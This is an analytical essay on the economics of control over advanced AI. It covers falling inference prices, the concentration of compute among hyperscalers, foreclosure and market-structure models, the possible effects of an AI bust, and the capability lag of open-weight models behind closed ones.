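# Who controls cheap advanced AI, and what that means for science, health, education and government

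## What cheap AI is and what it means to control it

Most users of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rent it as a service. A company such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, builds a model, runs it in large data centres and charges for the answers. The price of answers of a given quality has fallen steeply since 2023, so a student or a small clinic can now afford help that no one could buy a few years ago. A few companies and governments still control the chips and the most capable models, and can withdraw them. People disagree about whether low prices will weaken that control, including the people who run the companies.

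The best-known promise of cheap AI comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means each equal step up in ability multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. As evidence, he cited a 150-fold fall between early 2023 and mid-2024 in OpenAI's price per token, the small unit of text by which suppliers charge for using a model. At a tenfold annual rate, the price would have fallen only about thirtyfold over that year and a half, so the tenfold figure is rough.

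Together, the two observations show that last year's level of AI ability becomes cheap, while frontier models, the most capable at any given time, remain very expensive to build. "Cheap AI" here means a falling price for a fixed level of ability. That falling price does not determine who can afford to build a frontier model.

Altman saw a distributional problem in this, writing that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He floated a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. (Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs AI.) He thought that driving the price as low as possible might have the same effect. The two remedies differ more than he suggested, because a compute budget would entitle each person to capacity, whereas with a low price they would still have to buy it. Even a compute budget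 would depend on the owners of the machines to provide that capacity, and Altman did not say who they would be.

Altman's *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 post, proposed a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Altman imagined that with ten gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer, or might instead tutor every student on earth. If compute ran short, he wrote, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", and he argued for building more because nobody wants to make that choice. Until there is enough compute for both, whoever allocates it will have to choose.

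His later statements say more about that problem. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that power would either be held by a "small handful of companies" or be spread among people. He added that access alone would not be enough and that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes, but he didn't name any. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, came closer to doing so in June when they called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow them down when necessary. In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared control by a handful of companies or people, and that people frightened of AI escaping human control might help bring this about by trading liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in …*, took this as a jab at Dario Amodei,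 head of the rival company Anthropic, who wants stronger government safeguards. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* presented Altman as an opponent of regulation, but Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reported that he welcomed a federal safety framework three weeks later.

Altman has an interest here, since OpenAI sells the access he wants everyone to have. *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions*, an article on the news site The Decoder, points out that his April principles did not offer competing providers as an alternative to concentration. By his account, OpenAI could remain a central supplier to billions of people and still count as a force for decentralisation. Whether this is coherent depends on what "control" means, and knowing how the service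 works helps to answer that.

### From chips to answers

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, which happens before release, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust these numbers to improve the model's output. Inference means running the trained model to get answers, and it happens every time someone asks a question. Both use the same kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and the other half for research and training.

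Suppliers charge for inference by the token, with a higher rate for text the model writes than for text it reads. In July 2026 OpenAI set the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written; the larger GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2 and $12. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gives these prices in the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Reading a long report of 10,000 tokens and writing a 1,000-token summary therefore costs about a third of a cent on Luna and about three cents on Terra. Friar cautions that customers want a finished job, and that a cheap model can cost more if it needs several attempts and a person to check them.

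Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service or a cloud company the owner has licensed. They can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on machines of their choice, subject to its licence. OpenAI's frontier models are closed, though in 2025 it released two smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anthropic had released no open-weight models by August 2026, Wheatley noted, while nearly all the major Chinese developers publish their weights. Companies also use internal models that they have not released to anyone.

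The AI industry has four layers. Chipmakers form the bottom layer. The largest is Nvidia, which by the end of 2025 had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million of its H100 chips, about two thirds of the roughly 20 million for all makers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The second layer is the data centres that house the chips. Their largest owners, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are called hyperscalers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, and many more firms build applications on top of them, such as programs that draft a doctor's letters or mark homework. Some companies work in several layers. Google designs chips, owns data centres, develops frontier models and sells finished products. It also rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor.

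### Access, ownership and control

Someone has access to an AI system if they can use it. They own all or part of it if they own the chips, the buildings or the rights to the model. They control it if they decide what it does for other people and on what terms. A person or organization often has only one or two of the three. A school with a subscription has only access. Anthropic owns almost none of the machines that run its models, but it trains the models and sets most of the terms for their public use. Amazon owns many of those machines but does not decide how the models answer.

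The company that owns a data centre and the company that uses it can be different, and even competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to develop its own models. In 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to rent all of it and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

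A supplier of AI controls five things for the people who depend on it: price, admission, behaviour, continuity and data.

- Price is what use costs. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% in a single day in July 2026.
- Admission is who may use a system, and which version of it. Nvidia's official sales to China paused after the US government tightened its export controls on the H20 chip.
- Behaviour is what the system will and will not do. Soon after launching the video app Sora, Altman announced that rightsholders would be able to specify how users could depict their characters, "including not at all".
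- Continuity is whether the service goes on in the form that users rely on. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, Altman wrote that the company would discontinue it if most users did not feel better off and it could not fix the problem.
- Data is what the supplier learns from use and what it does with that knowledge. Friar wrote that the use of OpenAI's products reveals where customers find value and helps to shape its research.

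Several of these decisions look sensible, and the Nvidia case resulted from a government acting on a supplier. A lever is a power to decide, whether or not anyone abuses it. Contracts, competitors and laws can restrain its use. The restraint is probably strongest on price, because customers notice an increase at once and can compare offers. Users may not notice a change in how a model behaves, especially if they have no second system to compare it with.

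Once a hospital has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can no longer switch that copy off or see what staff type into it. If the hospital runs the copy on rented machines, the cloud company has some control over it. Developers depend in the same way on the companies that supply their computing power. Even as token prices fell, the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, Epoch AI reported, and developers that rent had to bid against each other for capacity.

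### Who holds the compute

Every model needs chips, so chip ownership is a first indication of who could control AI at its most basic level. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which are the number of simple calculations a chip can theoretically perform per second divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute by this measure at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total. All Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). By late November 2026, Epoch AI had published no later figure for the five companies' share.

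These numbers come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and they can be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about 5% (*Changelog*, 2026). An error of that size would move the hyperscalers' share by three or four percentage points, less than half of its rise since early 2024.

The distribution of compute looks different when measured by use rather than ownership. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute, owned or rented, that five leading American developers could use in December 2025. Each estimate is a wide range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

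| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have amounts of compute too close to rank with any confidence. OpenAI disclosed its electrical capacity, which narrows the estimate somewhat. DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because Google owns about five million H100-equivalents and does not say how many the laboratory gets. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and Google uses part of the rest to select advertisements and videos. Meta likewise uses many of its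 chips to choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook. In contrast, cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its share on long contracts, which give it some protection if a provider changes its mind about renting to it.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimated that between 12 and 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the running total if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six. Epoch AI, using slightly earlier estimates, concluded that they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for recommendation, image generation, biology and robotics. Five companies owned most AI compute,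 but a good deal of it was used for something other than frontier AI.

That may not last. In a simple illustration from May 2026, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share would then grow by a third annually, double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Epoch AI called this naive and expects the two companies' growth to slow if chip production cannot keep up. Figures from November 2026 still suggest that their share is rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year against threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power of newly sold chips was growing only about two and a half times a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to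 capacity, since part of the increase went on higher rents.

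## Why falling prices need not spread control

The price per token is a poor guide to how fast AI gets cheaper, because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the price of running a model on a whole benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Its three benchmarks cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) and repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified). The researchers took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model read and wrote on each benchmark, and multiplied them by the lowest price any provider was charging at the time. The prices come from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis and run from April 2024 to November 2025.

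They then fitted an equation to each benchmark separately:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time + error

The price is the cost of running the benchmark once. Performance is the model's score, rescaled so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time, and β₂ measures how the price of a given score changes over time. Because the equation uses the logarithm of price, a constant β₂ means the price falls by the same factor every year. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls to less than a fifth of its starting level in a year.

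The main results cover only models that offered good value when they appeared. They exclude any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, good-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| Software repair | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

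Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a five- to tenfold fall each year, so Altman's tenfold figure is at the top of their range. The software result is weak because it rests on only 13 data points and its interval extends below one, so prices may have risen. Prices also fell very unevenly. On the science questions, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

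Anyone with suitable machines can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. The researchers therefore used these models to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. Among good-value open-weight models, prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics. Chips became roughly 30% cheaper each year, and the researchers credit the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Most of the overall decline came from lower costs, and competition played a smaller part. A monopolist also usually cuts its price when its costs fall, so cheaper tokens alone don't mean that customers have gained bargaining power.

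But on the three benchmarks, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between three- and eighteenfold a year. This can happen even while inference gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much to reach as the old one. On the science benchmark, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. The range for record-holders is wide partly because each benchmark had only five to seven of them. Across all models, the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

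Suppose a company has a task that today's best system does for $1,000. If prices fall fivefold a year, the same quality of work will cost $200 after one year and $40 after two. If they fall tenfold a year, it will cost $10 after two years. By then a better system will exist. If the price of using the best system triples every year, the new one will cost $9,000 to use. If the price rises eighteenfold a year, it will cost $324,000. Hardly anyone would pay that for routine work, so growth at that rate probably can't last long outside a test.

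Falling prices help a company a great deal if it is happy with the old standard, but a company whose competitors can afford the $9,000 system may have fallen behind even though its own bill shrank. Gundlach and colleagues note that many consumers can use the best models today, but warn that access may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets if frontier models keep getting more expensive.

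### Average cost and the number of suppliers

So far this concerns what buyers pay. Whether low prices also spread control depends partly on how many companies can afford to be suppliers, and that follows from the way costs are built up. Training costs the same however many customers a developer wins, while the cost of inference grows with use. A developer's average cost per unit is

average cost = F/q + c

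where F is the fixed cost of training, q is the number of units it sells and c is the cost of running the model for one unit. Take a training cost of $5 billion and a running cost of $1 per unit. A developer that sells 5 billion units has an average cost of $2. A rival that spends the same on training but sells a tenth as much has an average cost of $11. If the larger company charges $2.50, it makes a profit and the smaller one loses $8.50 on every sale.

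Cheaper inference does not close this gap. If the running cost drops from $1 to 10 cents, the average cost becomes $1.10 for the large developer and $10.10 for the small one. The small developer's average cost is then more than nine times the large one's, up from five and a half times. A cheaper training run narrows the gap. If the training cost F falls to $500 million and the running cost stays at $1, the averages are $1.10 and $2, and a small developer with loyal customers might survive.

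Training costs have risen even as AI prices have fallen. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a finding that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. They add that one model can serve many industries, from copy-editing to health advice, so its owner can spread the training cost over all of them. A company that trained a frontier model only for hospitals would have to recover the whole cost from hospitals. Adapting another firm's model with medical data is cheaper, but it makes the company that firm's customer.

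A market of a given size can support fewer suppliers as each developer's fixed cost rises. If customers pay $20 billion a year more than the cost of running the models, and each developer must recover $5 billion a year in fixed costs, the market can support four developers. If the fixed cost triples while that surplus only doubles, it can support two. If both triple, it can still support four. Korinek and Vipra saw no way to tell whether investment needs or expected profits would grow faster.

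### Tipping and vertical integration

In September 2023 they had described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. To their surprise, a year later 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which suppliers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In the example above, that price would be $1, and every developer would lose its entire $5 billion.

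Losses like that cannot go on for ever. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which also went through years of fierce, unprofitable competition. Investors tolerated the losses because each hoped to own the survivor. Eventually only one or a few companies were left, and they began to earn monopoly profits.

The comparison between AI and platforms holds only in part. Economies of scale are at least as large in AI, and habit discourages users of both from switching. But people joined Facebook because their friends were there, while a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. User data helps improve a model, but it isn't the main source of better quality. If each extra batch of data adds less than the one before, a company that lags can catch up. Korinek and Vipra also point out that AI developers, unlike platforms, can use better models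 to build the next generation faster, so a lead may widen by itself unless progress becomes harder at the same time.

*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, an essay from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, objects to predicting companies' behaviour from the number of firms. It argues that companies innovate to reshape markets, so market structure is a by-product of past inventions. The arrival of 14 challengers within a year fits that account well. But the account is a weaker reply to Korinek and Vipra than to people who merely count firms, because Korinek and Vipra start from fixed costs. An invention that made frontier training cheap would answer their argument, but one that made models better at ten times the training cost would strengthen it.

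Their other worry is vertical integration, where one company operates in several layers of the industry. This often benefits customers. When a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer each add a profit margin, the final price includes all three, and a single owner has reason to charge less. Common ownership also removes the risk that a cloud company will raise its prices once a developer has built its software around that company's chips and it is too late to switch. The danger is foreclosure, in which a supplier uses its control of a needed input to weaken rivals that depend on it. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing its own models. Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" its partner, but they offered no evidence that it had done so.

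### When the supplier is also a competitor

The same thing can happen between the owner of a model and the companies that build applications on it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that control of this infrastructure will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs create the applications that reshape medicine and education. For oligopolists to win, the model's owner must gain by treating these companies badly, and it isn't obvious that it would, since they pay for access.

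*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) uses a formal model to work out when falling prices would spread control. In it, one supplier runs an AI model, sells access to it and offers its own application, while independent developers build competing applications on the same AI model. The supplier first sets the access fee and the quality of service, which includes speed, reliability and how much text the AI model can take in at once. It may give its own application better service than it gives the others. The developers see these terms and decide whether to enter. Every firm then chooses how much work to put into its application and what to charge, and consumers pick the application they like best.

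An application's quality is a weighted average of the service it receives from the AI model and the developer's own effort. The weight on service is α. Besanson puts it at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding tools, which depend heavily on the model, and at 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing. In his solution, the supplier gives rivals worse service than it gives itself if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the supplier's gain from customers who switch to its application when the quality gap widens, where m is the supplier's profit margin on that application, S is the application's market share and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the fee income that the supplier loses when bad service drives developers away, where p is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a given developer enters, q is the quality of service that developers get, and η measures how strongly their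 decision to enter responds to that quality.

As an illustration, suppose α is 0.8, the margin is 0.5, the supplier's share is 30% and each rival's share is 10%. The left side is then 0.096. With an access fee of 0.15 and ρ, η and q all at 0.5, the right side is 0.075, so the supplier favours itself. If developers can leave more easily and η rises to 0.8, the right side becomes 0.12 and the supplier no longer gains from favouring itself.

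If the access fee p halves and nothing else changes, the right side falls from 0.075 to 0.0375, and discrimination pays better. A supplier that earns little from selling access has little to lose by driving developers away. Low token prices could therefore make foreclosure more tempting, as long as the supplier still earns a good margin on its own products.

Besanson's condition holds whenever the supplier serves itself better than it serves others. A company may do that without sabotaging rivals, simply by investing heavily in its own product. In his model the outcome is still wasteful, because rivals get worse service than would be best for consumers and the supplier as a group, and they respond by putting less work into their own applications.

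In a two-period extension of the model, the supplier first treats all developers equally, and they spend money fitting their products to its AI model. In the second period they can leave only by paying a switching cost, so the supplier lowers the quality of the service they receive until they are just indifferent between staying and leaving. If a developer could earn $10 million with another supplier but would have to spend $4 million on the move, the first supplier can push the developer's profit down to $6 million before the developer leaves. Besanson calls this "open early, closed late". Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes a similar history for the large technology companies, which grew on the open standards of the internet and then built closed services on top.

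Besanson's model assumes one dominant supplier, which is its main limitation. By his own figures for April 2026, Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. A developer that gets poor service from one can try another, and some companies use software that routes each request to whichever AI model suits it. Besanson includes these options in η, which is a crude way to represent a whole competitor. He defends the simplification by arguing that many customers have built so much around one AI model that they depend on its owner even when there are other suppliers.

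Besanson also scored the suppliers by the size of the quality gap his model predicts, with service quality measured from zero to one. Google scored highest, at about 0.27, because it also owns Search, Android and office software that compete with its customers' products. OpenAI scored 0.20. Anthropic's consumer business scored only 0.02, because about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses and developers, whom it would risk losing if it favoured its own chatbot. Several inputs are his own judgements, and he presents the scores as a ranking of risks. Nobody had systematically measured the actual gaps.

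The conduct Besanson observed was mixed. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, added Anthropic's Claude models to its Copilot assistant in 2025 and 2026, apparently under pressure from competitors and European regulators. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code competes with products such as Cursor that run on the same Claude models. Besanson's model predicts that Anthropic may start to favour its own tool as that market matures, but in April 2026 he found no public evidence that it had.

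### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) also bases its scenarios on fixed costs and the ease of switching. Maximilian Gahntz, a policy adviser at the Economic Democracy Fund who wants less concentration in technology, asks whether AI models will become interchangeable and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. The possible answers lead to four market scenarios, which he wrote with European governments in mind.

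| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where control settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Applications and distribution, with cloud and chip companies still underneath |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | A few very large producers and the owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Little | Companies with exclusive data in a particular field, plus cloud and chip companies |
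| Big AI | No | A great deal | Frontier developers and the largest technology companies |

In Generic AI, models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. A hospital that dislikes one developer's terms can easily switch to another, so developers lose most of their control over prices and how models behave. That control may pass to the company that sells the hospital its record-keeping software, because it chooses which model to connect and sees the data. The models also still run in someone's data centre. Gahntz finds that providers of chips and compute win in all four scenarios, and five companies own most of that compute today.

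Brent Crude AI is named after the benchmark oil, because barrels of oil are largely interchangeable but only companies with enormous capital can drill. Buyers can make producers compete on price, which helps application developers, but they have only a few producers to choose from. If the reasoning about fixed costs is right, this is also the least stable of the four markets, because interchangeable products push prices down towards running costs while producers still have to recover what they spent on training. They could do so by merging, quietly avoiding price wars, or earning their profits elsewhere.

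In the Specialized Frontiers scenario, power moves to whoever holds data that others cannot get. General-purpose models are largely interchangeable, but a developer with exclusive medical images or factory records might keep a lasting lead in its field. Gahntz regards this scenario as Europe's best prospect because of the continent's industrial base. Even without one general AI company dominating every field, patients and teachers could still depend on a single supplier for radiology or school mathematics.

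In the Big AI scenario, each new generation of models takes more capital, and the leaders stay clearly better than the rest. Gahntz argues that only this scenario would justify investors' valuations of the frontier developers, because only it offers the prospect of oligopoly profits. The developers' owners therefore have a strong financial reason to prevent models from becoming interchangeable.

In April 2026, three suppliers had similar shares of business use, and their order had changed since 2023, when Anthropic held about 12%. This is some evidence against a single winner, but it does not mean the market is open. US antitrust agencies add the squares of firms' percentage shares and treat a market as highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. These three suppliers alone contribute about 2,050. Newcomers have reached the front, but at great expense. xAI had a model among the top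 three within 17 months of its founding in 2023, and Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum".

Anthropic's finances support the same conclusion. According to Besanson, its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion in March 2026, and more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year. To grow that much, Anthropic had to commit to very large payments to the companies whose machines it rents. The SpaceX lease alone, at its full $15 billion a year, would take half of Anthropic's revenue at the March 2026 rate. The lease would take all of the company's revenue if that rate halved, and a quarter if it doubled.

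Rent under a long contract behaves like F in the formula, because the company owes it however much it sells. So Anthropic's rise fits either of the scenarios with high capital needs. Whether the market is closer to Brent Crude AI or to Big AI depends on how readily customers would switch. We can't tell that from market shares alone, since a customer may stay because a model is better or because switching is a nuisance.

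The answer may also depend on how capable a model the user needs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by price and score in November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle range, while closed models held most of the best scores. A school that needs last year's quality could be in something like Generic AI while a drug company that needs the most capable models is in Big AI. The French-language tutor and the molecule designer would then face different suppliers, with different powers over them. In *The moat is moot*, a blog post defending the developers' valuations, Nicolas (2026) accepts that any single model soon becomes a commodity but argues that the profits will go to whoever keeps producing the next one.

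### If the boom ends

All of this assumes that investors keep funding AI. In late November 2026, after two weeks of violent swings in share prices, people in Silicon Valley and the White House were asking what would happen if investors stopped, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). Economists disagreed about how much a bust would damage the American economy. There are also arguments both ways about whether a bust would spread control of AI.

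A crash could loosen the largest companies' hold, because data centres would come up for sale at a fraction of what they cost to build and the buyers would start with a much lower F. In the earlier example, a developer that spent $5 billion and sold 500 million units had an average cost of $11. If it could instead buy what it needed from a bankrupt competitor for $1 billion, its average cost would be $3, and the competitor's investors would have paid the other $4 billion.

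Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Lenders and investors tend to withdraw from small companies in a crash, so those companies may lack the money to buy assets when they become cheap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use profits from their other businesses. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School, in Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), thought that the largest technology companies were well insulated from a bust. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that, in good times and bad, cloud companies can absorb losses on AI products while they collect rent from other developers.

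Large companies have already absorbed smaller ones while money was plentiful. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in these deals. None of the three was formally a merger, so the usual merger review did not clearly apply. A crash would leave more companies in Inflection's position and fewer bidders for them.

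Past infrastructure booms often left behind something useful to others, such as cheap railways or telephone cables that outlasted their original investors. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this is less likely with AI, because the owners of the infrastructure are better placed to keep the gains, whether the boom lasts or collapses. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, while a railway line can carry trains for generations. The paper allows for one exception, open-weight models that have already been released, which other people could go on using and improving even if their makers went bankrupt.

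## Open-weight models as an alternative to renting

Nobody can switch off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Jared Grogan of Universitas AI thinks this has already ended the period when a few developers could hope to control AI. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects a market like an electricity grid, with "multiple providers, near-commodity pricing, value captured by users".

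Grogan's argument starts with the cost of training. In April 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic projected that a frontier training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and reportedly cost under $6 million to train. DeepSeek also published its methods, including a mixture of experts, which avoids most of the calculation by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at each step. If many teams can train good models this way and give away the weights, any company with suitable machines can sell access to the models, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of running them. Grogan writes that a customer can swap one model service for another in an afternoon. Profits then go to whoever owns something harder to copy, such as a health system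 with thirty years of patient records.

DeepSeek's R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already released, whereas Amodei was talking about models that did not exist yet. R1 is therefore good evidence that following the leading developers is cheap, but little evidence of what it costs to lead. Customers have also kept paying to rent models. By Grogan's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By Besanson's count, it reached $30 billion in March 2026, the month Grogan published. Grogan can reply that revenue isn't profit, and that the developers pass most of what they earn to the companies that supply their compute. But in that case control moves to those suppliers and remains concentrated. Grogan accepts this, and expects Nvidia and the cloud companies to keep their profits because moving a hospital's data from one cloud to another is slow and expensive,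 unlike changing models.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for 88% of business use, which shows how far the market still is from a commodity. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, and he uses the figure to argue for them. It comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The figure is an estimate of American companies' use of models through programming interfaces in finished products, so it leaves out consumers and the rest of the world. Besanson's April 2026 shares for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google add up to 77%. The two figures may not be comparable, but by either one most business customers were still renting from three suppliers.

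### How far behind open-weight models are

If open-weight models were as good as closed ones, few people would need to rent from the leaders. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the world's best model between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. To measure the lag for each day in the 2026 period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and counted back to the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better.

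"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. Index scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from randomly redrawn benchmark results, and they counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher index score, the lag grew to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses results from Artificial Analysis to count the days individual open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, which Amazon had released two days before, was 177 days behind. These figures are for single models and change with every release, while Epoch's figure averages five months.

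The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

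All these estimates may understate the lag for someone using a model on their own work. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, and Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models probably do this more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which are more like a hospital's own records.

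### When a few months matter

Suppose a closed model first turns a doctor's notes into a good letter in January. If open-weight models lag by four months, one can do the same in May. After that one-time wait, the hospital loses nothing by using the open-weight model for its letters, however much the best models improve. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes enormous savings once an open-weight model can do a given task, but also points out that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones never fully catch up.

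In a race the same four months come round every year, because what counts is being better than somebody else. A drug company looking for a molecule before its competitors is in a race, and so is a security team looking for a flaw before attackers find it. How much the lag costs them depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. So closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

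2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the factor would rise to about three. The difference in ability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up in about eleven months, but the average lag in Epoch's data is lengthening and gives no sign that they are catching up. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

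### What a hospital gains by downloading

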